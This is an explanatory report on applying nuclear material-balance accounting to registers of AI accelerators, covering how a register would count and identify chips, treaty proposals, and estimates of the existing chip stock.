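# Material accountancy of AI accelerators from fabrication to disposal

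## How nuclear accounting works and why it might be applied to AI chips

Material accountancy is a method for checking that a stock of something dangerous is still where its keepers have recorded it. Nuclear inspectors apply it to uranium and plutonium. A plant's operator records what comes in and goes out, calculates what should be left, and then measures what is left. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF. Since at least 2022, AI governance researchers have suggested keeping similar records of accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU. No such record of the world's accelerators exists yet.

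One reason to keep a ledger of AI chips is that it could help enforce limits on digital minds. A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, such as an emulated human brain or an AI system with experiences or interests that matter morally. Nobody knows whether any exist yet. If a society decided to license such minds or cap their number, it could not enforce the rule by watching the software, because copying a file leaves the original in place and may leave no record. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, and that one person's use of them leaves no less for others, whereas the hardware is tangible and comes from a very concentrated industry. The paper is about AI in general, but the argument also applies to digital minds.

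Running the copy, however, requires hardware. An authority that knew how many capable chips were unaccounted for could therefore calculate the maximum number of minds that could be running secretly on them, even if it knew nothing about the files. This maximum would cover only the missing chips. A licensed data centre could still run an unlicensed mind on recorded chips, and inspectors would have to examine what the chips are doing to detect it.

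### The material balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Under the procedure described in its glossary (IAEA, 2022), the operator first divides the plant into material balance areas. Each area's boundary is drawn so that it is possible to determine how much nuclear material crosses it and, when necessary, how much is inside. A state with many small holders of nuclear material can put them all into one "catch-all" area. A similar area might suit the universities and small firms that own a few accelerators each.

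The operator then records every transfer across the boundary and every change within it. From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory, and the stretch between two inventories is the material balance period. At its end the operator closes the balance:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of the additions, Y the sum of the removals and PE the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. A positive MUF means that the physical count found less than the book inventory. PE then becomes PB for the next period. The national authority reports these accounts to the IAEA, whose inspectors check them with their own measurements. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which looks for lessons for AI treaties, describes how states declare the amount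 and location of all their nuclear material and inspectors regularly verify the accounts on site.

Additions include imports, receipts from other areas and plutonium bred in a reactor. Removals (Y) include exports, shipments, material burned up in a reactor, measured waste, and what the IAEA calls "other loss", which covers accidents and theft. MUF therefore measures only unexplained losses. If an operator reports a theft, the stolen material is added to Y and MUF falls back to zero, though the material is still gone. An authority worried about secret digital minds would have to add reported thefts back to MUF.

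The equation also depends on someone determining PE independently of the book figure. An operator who copies that figure will always get a MUF of zero, even if material is missing.

### A data centre with 50 chips missing

A hypothetical data centre begins the year with 10,000 accelerators, receives 2,000 and removes 500, so it should hold 11,500 at the end of the year. Staff physically count 11,450.

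MUF = (10,000 + 2,000 − 500) − 11,450 = 50

Most of the likely explanations are innocent. The counters may have missed a few servers; six servers with eight accelerators each, plus two loose cards, would account for all 50. A technician may have returned 50 faulty chips to the manufacturer without logging them. The supplier may have delivered 1,950 chips but invoiced for 2,000, which nuclear accountants call a shipper–receiver difference. Or the opening count may have been 50 too high. But an employee may also have stolen the chips, or the operator may have sold them off the books or moved them to an undeclared building.

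Next year's balance can help distinguish a miscount from a real loss. If the counters overlooked 50 chips, next year's opening figure will be 50 too low, and a correct count at the end of the year will give a MUF of −50. If the chips have left, the opening figure will be right and the next MUF will be zero. But this check takes a year, and anyone using the chips illicitly will have had them in the meantime.

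MUF is also a net figure. If sixty chips were missing and inspectors found ten unrecorded ones, MUF would be only fifty. For countable objects, inspectors therefore identify items as well as count them. By matching serial numbers against the list, they can detect the sixty missing chips and the ten unrecorded ones separately.

A careful thief would keep the loss from showing up as a MUF of 50. The IAEA lists ways a state might conceal a diversion of nuclear material, and several apply directly to a server hall. The table gives made-up examples for the same data centre, each hiding the loss of 50 chips.

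| Method of concealment | Version in the data centre | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overstate removals | Log 550 chips as removed instead of 500 | Book inventory falls to 11,450; MUF is 0 |
| Understate additions | Log 1,950 chips as received instead of 2,000 | Book inventory falls to 11,450; MUF is 0 |
| Borrow from another site | Bring in 50 chips for the day of the count | Count rises to 11,500; MUF is 0 |
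| Substitute dummies | Leave 50 dead boards in the slots | Count rises to 11,500; MUF is 0 |

An inspector needs evidence from outside the operator's books to detect any of these. The supplier's sales records would expose the second, and simultaneous counts at both sites would expose the third. Someone has to switch the boards on to find the dead ones. A MUF of zero is weak evidence on its own that nothing has been diverted, so nuclear inspectors also use seals and cameras.

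### When a gap is normal, and when it matters

Whether a MUF of 50 is alarming depends on the type of facility. In what the IAEA calls an item facility, all the material stays in separate, identifiable units that nobody opens or alters on site. Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities. Their MUF should be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem that should be investigated, though it may be only an accounting mistake.

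Bulk handling facilities, such as enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants, hold material as liquid, gas, powder or small unnumbered pieces like pellets. Their operators expect some material unaccounted for (MUF), because every weighing and chemical analysis carries some error and because material lodges in pipes, filters and equipment. Operators mostly have to estimate this residue, called hold-up, from models, and some of it comes out only when workers dismantle the plant. Inspectors compare MUF with sigma MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would produce. A thief can try to stay within that margin by taking small amounts over a long period.

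A data centre is an item facility, because accelerators arrive as finished packages and remain separate objects. The 50 missing chips come to about 0.4 per cent of the book inventory. A gap of that proportion would be unremarkable at a plant that reprocesses plutonium, where the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent in closing the balance. In the data centre, it means that 50 particular chips are not where they should be. The main problem with a chip ledger is therefore probably false, incomplete or absent records rather than measurement. Chip factories are a less clear case, since a silicon wafer yields a variable number of working processors.

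Nuclear inspectors also need to know how large a loss would be dangerous. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. These figures allow for losses in processing, so they are not critical masses. The IAEA also estimates conversion time, which is the time needed to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. This is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors consider these times when planning how often to visit. They look for both abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity is taken at once, and protracted diversion, in which it is taken in small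 amounts over the balance period.

Nobody has set a significant quantity for accelerators. If the purpose is to prevent unlicensed digital minds, a natural choice would be the number of chips needed to run one mind, which depends on how much computing power a mind needs. If one chip were enough, the invented data centre would have lost 50 significant quantities. If a mind needed 10,000 chips, 50 missing chips would matter only as part of a pattern, but 200 data centres each short by 50 would together have lost enough to run one mind, without any single balance looking serious. Conversion time could be short because chips need no chemical processing. Someone who already had servers, power and a copy of the software could probably put stolen accelerators to work within days, so an annual count would come far too late to prevent it.

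Chips also differ greatly in computing power, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, or H100e. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Each Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, so 50 missing TPUv7s would be a loss of about 115 H100e. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specification.

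Nuclear accountants use a similar unit, the "effective kilogram". For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms of uranium is 4 effective kilograms at 20 per cent enrichment but only 0.16 at 4 per cent. A chip ledger would need both a package count and a weighted unit. It would have to count packages because chips go missing as whole packages, but if it recorded only that count, an operator could replace 50 new chips with 50 old ones and the books would still balance.

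### How far chips resemble uranium

The comparison is strongest at the point of production. Sastry and colleagues observe that uranium enrichment and chip fabrication are both long, difficult and expensive processes that outsiders could in principle monitor. Chip production may even be easier to monitor, because fewer companies are involved. Each dual-use good on the list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in the chip supply chain have only one. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen factories able to make chips below the 14-nanometre generation as of 2023, and argues that this makes a register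 more tractable than it would be for an ordinary commodity.

In other respects, chips are less like nuclear material. They emit no radiation, which makes them harder to detect at ports and border crossings and rules out the many nuclear inspection techniques that match radioactive emissions to the chemistry of the material. Serial numbers partly compensate by letting an inspector tell one accelerator from another, which is impossible with grams of plutonium in solution. But they help only once an inspector has found the chip, so they can't reveal chips held in an undeclared warehouse.

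Chips also age far faster than uranium, whose isotope uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, puts the life cycle of AI chips at typically only a few years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the chips sold in a quarter three years from now would have more than fifteen times the computing power of those sold in a quarter today, and chips lost today would be a trivial share of the total.

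How long a stockpile of old chips remains a concern depends on what the chips might be used for. In a race to build the most capable AI, old chips soon become uncompetitive. For running digital minds, the absolute amount of computing power matters, so an accelerator that can run a mind today will still be able to run it in three years if it has not broken down, even if better chips have appeared.

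Accelerators also have much wider civilian uses than highly enriched uranium. Few people have an innocent reason to own the uranium, whereas the same accelerator may serve a chatbot, a hospital or a film studio, so possession doesn't reveal the owner's intent. Sastry and colleagues note that one can infer a narrower set of uses for enriched uranium than for a highly capable AI model. They also warn that controls on computing power can threaten personal privacy and leak commercial secrets, and they recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI hardware. That exemption could leave a gap in a ledger meant to bound digital minds, because the exempt hardware could run a mind that turned out to need little computing power.

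AI chips also differ from nuclear material in two more fundamental ways. First, Sastry and colleagues describe chips as the place where the process happens, not the material it transforms. An accelerator processing data is more like a centrifuge enriching uranium than like the uranium. Second, a chip is not used up. Eight kilograms of diverted plutonium might make one bomb, but a diverted chip can run one model this year and a different one the next, so the harm grows the longer it stays missing.

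The other concerns knowledge. Bomb designs have often not been enough for a state to build a bomb, so leaks of information have not undone the nuclear regime. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Whoever receives the weights can skip nearly all the computing that went into training. A leaked digital mind would be similar. Whoever held the file would need only the hardware to run it, so counting chips matters more than it would if creating the mind were the difficult part.

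### Earlier proposals, and the missing balance

In October 2022, Cullen O'Keefe, who later co-wrote the paper with Sastry, posted a forum question under his first name, *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows* (Cullen, 2022). It described "stock and flow accounting" as a likely building block of any maximally secure scheme for governing computing power. Holders would declare to regulators, in real time, which uniquely numbered chips they held, and would face penalties for undeclared or unauthorised transfers. O'Keefe asked readers for historical parallels and listed fissile material first among his own.

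Others have had similar ideas. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a proposal for a chip-tracking body, cites Yonadav Shavit's plan for checking large training runs, which needs a directory of chip owners to show that a developer has reported all of its activity. It also cites an annex in which Baker considers how inspectors might use nuclear methods to verify accounts of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues include an international chip registry among their illustrative policies. Later authors have designed registries in more detail, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explicitly compares its registry to IAEA safeguards.

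The closest match to the nuclear procedure comes from Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), which looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. Nuclear plants must file a physical inventory listing, an itemised statement of all the material on site, which is the PE in the equation. Krawec's counterpart is a confidential "hardware inventory report" in which a developer or data-centre operator would list its chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. She considers the idea sound enough but rates its present feasibility as low, because it needs a central body with the power to compel the reports, and none exists.

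Nobody has yet drawn up a full balance for AI chips, and the public data cover mainly one term of it. Epoch AI's sales database estimates how many accelerators the largest designers have delivered, going back to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. These deliveries correspond to X in the equation, and the estimates are uncertain, with most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals spanning a factor of about two. The database does not explicitly subtract chips that owners have retired, so it has no Y, and no inspector has made the physical counts that would supply PB and PE. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* also estimates who owns the chips, but it leaves smuggled ones out of its figures for China. In December 2024 the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) reported that neither exporters nor officials at the US Department of Commerce had a reliable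 way to know who held AI chips once they had left the country.

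## What a chip register would record

A chip register would record the identity, holder, location and status of each accelerator. The register can be compared with a physical count only if the people who keep it and the people who count agree on what "one chip" means. Nvidia's own sales figures show how easily their definitions could differ.

### What counts as one chip

CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) cites an Nvidia presentation that put shipments of Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, at six million. Epoch AI cites an Nvidia disclosure of three million through October 2025. Both figures describe the same goods, but the first is a count of dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing, and the second is a count of finished accelerators, or packages, which contain two dies each. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm,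 predicted that Nvidia's shifting convention for counting GPUs would be "a constant point of clarification".

Confusing dies with packages would cause a false alarm in a material balance. If the additions came from Nvidia's presentation, where each die is counted as a GPU, and the physical inventory came from people counting packages, three million accelerators would appear to be missing when none were. In the same presentation, Nvidia forecast sales of 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, which would mean ten million packages if each held two dies.

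Several stages of assembly lie between a die and a working data centre. Epoch AI describes how advanced packaging joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a single base. According to SemiAnalysis, each package of Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, has eight of these stacks, which hold 288 gigabytes in total. Manufacturers then mount packages on boards, boards in servers and servers in racks. A register could count dies, packages, boards, servers or racks.

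| Unit | What a count would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Die | Silicon that disappears before packaging; both halves of a two-die package | Whether the die ever became a working accelerator |
| Package | Any finished accelerator that leaves | Loose dies and memory not yet in a package |
| Board | Complete boards that leave | A package that someone has taken off the board and replaced |
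| Server | Complete machines that leave | Accelerators taken out of a case that stays behind |
| Rack | Large removals, visible at a glance | Gaps inside a rack that may hold 72 packages |

The chip package is the best main unit for the register. It is the smallest item that can run AI software once plugged in, and data-centre staff normally have no reason to open one. Boards are a less stable unit because suppliers change what they put on them. For example, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia planned to sell the B300 on its own module instead of as part of a finished board.

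Each package's entry could list the dies inside it and give the server and rack as part of its location. If a technician moved an accelerator from a failed server to a working one, only the location in its entry would change. Chip factories would still need to count dies, since the dies there have not been packaged yet.

### Counting computing power as well as chips

A register also needs a total in H100-equivalents (H100e), which depends on the definition it adopts. Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer another definition. Their paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It sets one H100e at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second,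 or at a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 15,824, where

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied

The factor of 2 is there because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. For the H100, that gives 989 × 16 = 15,824.

These definitions can give different H100e counts for other chips. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a chip that handled both at 989 trillion operations per second would count as one H100e under the treaty's 16-bit definition and about half of one under Epoch AI's 8-bit definition. SemiAnalysis reports that the B300 performs over 50 per cent more 4-bit operations than the equivalent B200, because Nvidia replaced many of the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. A count based on 8-bit speed would not reflect any gain confined to 4-bit operations. Recording each chip's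 speed in every format, along with its memory, would be safer because the H100e total could then be recalculated when the definition changes.

A total in H100e cannot replace the count of items. An operator who lost ten Google TPUv7s, at about 2.3 H100e each, could bring in 23 unrecorded H100s and leave the total unchanged. Checking both figures can still miss a substitution. If an operator lost two chips of 2 H100e each and replaced them with one of 1 H100e and one of 3 H100e, the count and the total would both stay the same, and the swap could be detected only from the chips' individual identities.

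### Which chips to include

If a register covers only chips above a certain performance, designers can build chips that fall just below the cut-off. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the H100 and H200 exceed the American export limit on total processing performance (TPP) by almost ten times, and that Nvidia designed the weaker H20 to comply with export thresholds. If the cut-off were one-tenth of an H100, ten chips just under it would together nearly match an H100, and the register would include none of them.

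Scher and colleagues' draft sets limits for groups of chips rather than single chips, because they see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced processors. A group counts as a "covered chip cluster" if its combined computing power exceeds 16 H100e or its combined memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, and if the chips are in the same place, share a fast network or work on the same tasks. Two H100 servers with eight chips each would be exactly at the limit and would not have to be registered, but three in one building would. Five B300s would exceed the limit on memory alone. Gaming cards and ordinary processors would also count if someone could configure enough of them to run AI.

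The figure of 16 comes from the time needed to train an AI model. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which their draft treaty starts to monitor training, and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Together the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely be affected. The draft asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of smaller quantities. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip but decided against it, partly because they expect few chips to remain outside clusters once the clusters are registered.

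For a register meant to limit digital minds, a cut-off based on training could be far too high. If a mind needed 4 H100e, a holder could run four such minds on 16 H100s without registering anything. Better software could also make any fixed limit obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year, and infer that the size of cluster worth monitoring falls at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100e, that size would drop below one H100 within three years. Nobody knows whether the computation needed to run a digital mind would fall as fast.

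Consumer hardware is the largest deliberate omission. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes monitoring data-centre accelerators but not gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. He argues that policing people's own computers would be ethically unacceptable, and that the largest training runs need the fast connections between chips that gaming cards lack. But he notes that running a finished model needs far less communication between chips, so people can do it on consumer cards. The exemption is therefore riskier for a register concerned with running minds than for one concerned with training.

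Older accelerators may also be hard to register. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme requires, and that governments might be unable to find them all. Nvidia alone has since reported shipping seven million Hopper and Blackwell packages. Public sales data can't fill the gap left by exempt hardware, because Epoch AI's database covers only flagship AI chips (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*).

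Registering data centres could cover some of what a chip threshold leaves out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a second register for data centres, including those that have no AI chips but could hold them later. One possible threshold is a power draw of 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. This would cover a warehouse of gaming cards but not a few dozen accelerators in an office.

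### Telling one chip from another

An identifier needs to be hard both to copy and to erase. A holder who copies one can pass off a dummy as a registered chip, and a thief who erases one can sell a stolen chip that seems to have no history. The four main kinds of identifier differ considerably in how well they resist copying and erasure.

| Identifier | How an inspector reads it | Needs power? | How hard to copy | How hard to erase |
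|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | By eye or with a scanner | No | Easy | Easy |
| Electronic chip ID (ECID) | Through test pins on the board | Yes | Hard to write into another real chip | Easier to corrupt than to rewrite |
| Device key | By asking the chip to sign a message | Yes | Hard unless someone extracts the key | Possible by damaging the circuit |
| Physical fingerprint | By measuring the chip's electrical behaviour | Yes | Very hard | Possible by damaging the circuit |

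Printed serial numbers suit warehouses, where plugging in every item would be impractical, but they are weak evidence because anyone can print another label. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip as well, which lets an inspector compare the label with the electronic version. If a chip no longer powers up, the inspector may have only the label to check.

An ECID typically identifies a die by its production lot, its wafer and its position on that wafer, according to nacicankaya's Substack post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. The factory writes it into one-time fuses while testing the wafer, before packaging. An inspector can read it with a standard adapter without opening the package. The fuses change in only one direction, so a forger might spoil the number by blowing more of them. Resetting it to a chosen value would require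 opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with specialised equipment, which could leave traces for a laboratory to find. nacicankaya infers from industry practice, without confirmation from TSMC, that the company's AI chips carry such an ID and that the company still has the records.

An ECID is only a number, so a purpose-built dummy could return a missing chip's number. A device key gives better protection because the secret never leaves the chip. The inspector sends a random message, the chip signs it with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public key in the register. Because the message is new each time, a recorded answer would not pass. The exchange can also take place over a network, so inspectors can check chips remotely.

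Even a device key can fail if the holder has enough time and skill. Shavit reports that hardware security experts generally expect that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, including by stealing its keys. He hopes later inspection will catch such attacks, since most damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide.

No two dies come out of the factory exactly alike, and physical fingerprints rely on the tiny differences between them. Engineers can build a circuit, called a physically unclonable function, whose response to a given input depends on these differences, and record its responses before the chip is sold. To copy it, a forger would have to reproduce variations that the original manufacturer could not control. Sastry and colleagues mention the technique only as a preliminary idea, and they regard adding a unique identifier cheaply without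 harming the chip as an unsolved problem.

A register could hold several identifiers for each package, including two ECIDs for a two-die package, so that a forger would have to make all of them agree. For chips already in use, the register may have to accept whatever identifiers exist. The MIRI draft calls for serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available".

### The main proposals

Existing proposals would use the register for different purposes, which affects who reports and what they report. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors examine a random sample of a company's chips for traces of forbidden training runs. This fails if the company owns chips the inspectors don't know about, so an international consortium of governments would keep a directory of owners. The consortium would track wafers from the factory through cutting and packaging to the final buyer, and whoever last held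 any missing goods would be responsible for them. Owners would report later resales and damage, and the random inspections would also test the directory's accuracy.

Sastry and colleagues propose a ledger in which producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers of new, cutting-edge chips bound for AI supercomputers. Auditors would use it to detect diversion and decide who was liable. The ledger would give a holder's full stock only if somebody also recorded the opening inventory, because it would omit chips sold before it began. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* places the duty on chipmakers and their suppliers, who would report production volumes, specifications and sales. Those reports would help account for additions to the stock, but production totals cannot show which chip has disappeared.

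Baker (2023) describes a stricter system in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, but says it is not a policy recommendation. States would have to report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip, and of the machines that make them. They could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and places that destroy chips, or in transit between these for a limited time. A chip found anywhere else would be a violation, regardless of its paperwork. Baker also suggests that sites should have to hold chips for a minimum period before sending them on, so that an operator could not answer every request to see a chip by claiming to have just shipped it.

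Article V of the MIRI draft is the most specific about deadlines. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country would submit a register of its covered clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and identifiers of the chips and how they connect to one another. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone planning to move AI chips, at home or abroad, would have to give at least 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body, whose inspectors could watch the move. In an emergency, the notice could come later. These deadlines would work well for honest holders, but the notice period covers only the moves that a holder reports, and a chip stolen the day after an update could be missing for almost three months before the next update was due.

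Two other papers suggest easier places to start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a register in which owners report their chips and locations to a central regulator and every sale triggers an update. It rates the feasibility as high and estimates that the register could be set up in less than a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes that the United States and its allies begin with their own register, covering state-of-the-art chips from fabrication to destruction. Fewer countries would have to agree, but the register would no longer track chips that left the group.

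### One chip's entry

Suppose a register combined Shavit's chain of custody with the deadlines in Article V. A two-die accelerator would first appear as two entries. In March, the factory tests a wafer, writes an ECID into each die and reports both dies. In April, a packaging plant joins the two dies to their memory, closes their entries and opens one for the package. The new entry lists both ECIDs, the printed serial number, the model, the memory and a computing power of, say, 2.5 H100e.

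The package then goes to a server maker. Both companies have to confirm the handover before the register lists a new holder, because otherwise the seller could report a fake sale and keep the chip. In May, the server maker delivers the finished machine to a data centre, and the entry now lists the building, rack and server. The operator includes the chip in its report every 90 days.

Two years later, the operator sells 100 of these accelerators to a company abroad. The operator gives 14 days' notice, the technical body approves the sale, and the two governments agree on the route and on who will have custody. The register marks all 100 as in transit. If the buyer confirms only 98, the other two stay listed under the last confirmed holder until someone explains what happened. If the seller reports them stolen, the register should mark them as missing and keep their entries open, because a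 stolen chip can still run.

Our accelerator arrives safely and eventually fails. Under the MIRI draft, it would still count as a working chip until the technical body certified its destruction. The certificate closes the chip's entry, but the register's keepers should not delete the entry. If an inspector later reads the same ECID on a chip in use, the old entry shows that either the certificate was false or someone has forged the ID.

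### Objections to keeping a register

A register could be used to watch ordinary people, which is one reason Sastry and colleagues favour exempting small-scale hardware. They also note that governments already track people's movements across borders and many economic transactions. American businesses, for example, must report cash payments of more than $10,000. The exemption answers most of the privacy objection today, since few people have a data-centre accelerator at home. It would be less effective if digital minds could run on a gaming card.

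Companies worry instead that competitors could learn their plans. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator that pooled firms' reports on how they use computing power would be a uniquely attractive target for commercial and state spies. Staff who moved between the regulator and rival firms could also carry secrets. A chip register would reveal less, since it would record where the chips were and not what they computed, but regular updates would still show how quickly a company was expanding.

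Baker replies that states have accepted similar or worse disclosures before. Nearly all agreed to reveal the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under the proposal for an allied register, governments would share only limited, aggregated information about data centres and cloud computing. This would protect more secrets, but foreign inspectors can't match serial numbers against aggregated data, so somebody they trust would still need to see the full list.

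The register's keepers might also abuse their power. Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive policymakers might misuse the information. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their treaty could serve authoritarian ends, but they consider the alternative worse, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent AI. That argument will persuade only those who think such an AI is a serious prospect, and it does little to support a register meant for digital minds. Their proposed safeguards of control by several countries, narrow legal powers and transparency would apply more widely, but would not remove the military risk of giving others a list of data centres. The draft lists easier disabling as an advantage of concentrating chips, but a government may be less willing to make its own chips easier to disable.

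Rival states may not trust the record keeper. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Their draft therefore gives both countries a seat on the governing council and a veto over the technical body, and each would continue to gather its own intelligence. The drawback is that either country could block a change to the rules. The head of the technical body could lower the 16-H100e limit at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

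Taiwan poses a problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its political status is disputed. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that a chip treaty could use a similar arrangement.

Technical measures could make it harder to alter the records in secret. Nacicankaya's post recommends that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its production records, which would expose later changes without revealing the contents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to record chip serial numbers on a blockchain. Neither method can show that the original entries were true.

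The nuclear record gives some support to the idea that distrustful states can share accounts. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But these safeguards repeatedly failed to detect nuclear facilities that states had never declared, and a chip register would have the same weakness.

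## Counting the chips that already exist

A chip register has to begin with a list of the accelerators that people already own. This opening inventory, PB in the balance equation, is the hardest entry to get right because there is no earlier balance to check it against. For sales made after the register starts, inspectors could compare the seller's report with the buyer's, but a chip bought in 2022 and resold in 2024 may have left only a pair of old invoices.

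Suppose a country holds 100,000 accelerators when the register opens. It declares 95,000 and keeps the other 5,000 in a building it does not mention. Over the next year it truthfully reports 50,000 purchases and 10,000 removals. Inspectors visit every declared site and count 135,000 chips.

MUF = (95,000 + 50,000 − 10,000) − 135,000 = 0

The next balance starts from 135,000, and it and every later balance can also close at zero. The hidden chips never show up as missing because they were never recorded. An overstatement is much easier to find. If the country had declared 105,000 chips, the first count would have come up 5,000 short.

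Nuclear inspectors distinguish between the correctness of a declaration (the declared material is really there) and its completeness (the state has left nothing out). They can establish correctness by counting, but to judge completeness they also need an independent estimate of how much material there should be. For accelerators, this means working out how many the makers have sold.

### Working back from revenue

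Chipmakers rarely publish unit sales, but most of them publish revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation gets from one to the other. For one Nvidia product in one quarter, the calculation is roughly:

chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × product's share ÷ average price

Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of compute revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It infers each product's share mainly from Nvidia's remarks to investors, such as the statement that Blackwell made up nearly 70 per cent of data-centre compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025.

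Prices are harder to establish, partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. SemiAnalysis's price for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips works out at $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, and a figure from the bank HSBC at $36,000. Some of that money pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately. Epoch AI settles on $33,000 to $42,000 for this version of the chip and calls its choice of range "somewhat unprincipled".

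Counting Google's TPUs requires more guesswork, since Google publishes neither sales nor prices. Epoch AI starts from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which manages TPU production, and estimates how much of it comes from Google. It then estimates each chip's price by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 if the profit margin is 60 per cent, but for $2,000 if it is 50 per cent. At the lower price, the same revenue would mean 25 per cent more chips.

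Epoch AI handles these doubts by using ranges for the uncertain inputs instead of single values. Its models for Google and AMD draw random values from the ranges, repeat the division many times, and report the median with a 90 per cent interval. The Nvidia estimates have similar intervals. Epoch AI estimates that 541,000 B300s were sold in the third quarter of 2025, with an interval of 461,000 to 638,000.

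The table adds up the quarterly medians for each maker, except for Amazon and Cambricon, where it uses newer figures from the methodology.

| Maker | Main evidence | Packages sold (approximate) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue, estimated prices | 9.5 million | 2022 to October 2025 |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue, modelled prices | 5.7 million | Late 2022 to early November 2025 |
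| Amazon | Company disclosure for Trainium2; analysts for older chips | 1.4 million Trainium2, plus 0.2 to 1 million older chips | 2024 and 2025 |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates | 1.25 million | 2024 and 2025 |
| AMD | Partial disclosures, estimated prices | 0.8 million | 2024 to September 2025 |
| Cambricon | Annual report | 0.14 million | 2024 and 2025 |

The sum is at least 19 million packages, so a register opened at the end of 2025 would have needed about that many entries. The packages vary greatly in computing power. A Google TPU v5e, the most numerous TPU in the data, counts as about 0.2 H100e, and an Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5.

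### Testing the estimates against company figures

Analysts can check Epoch AI's model against shipment figures disclosed by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper packages (the H100 and H200) and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell packages through October 2025, excluding China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell.

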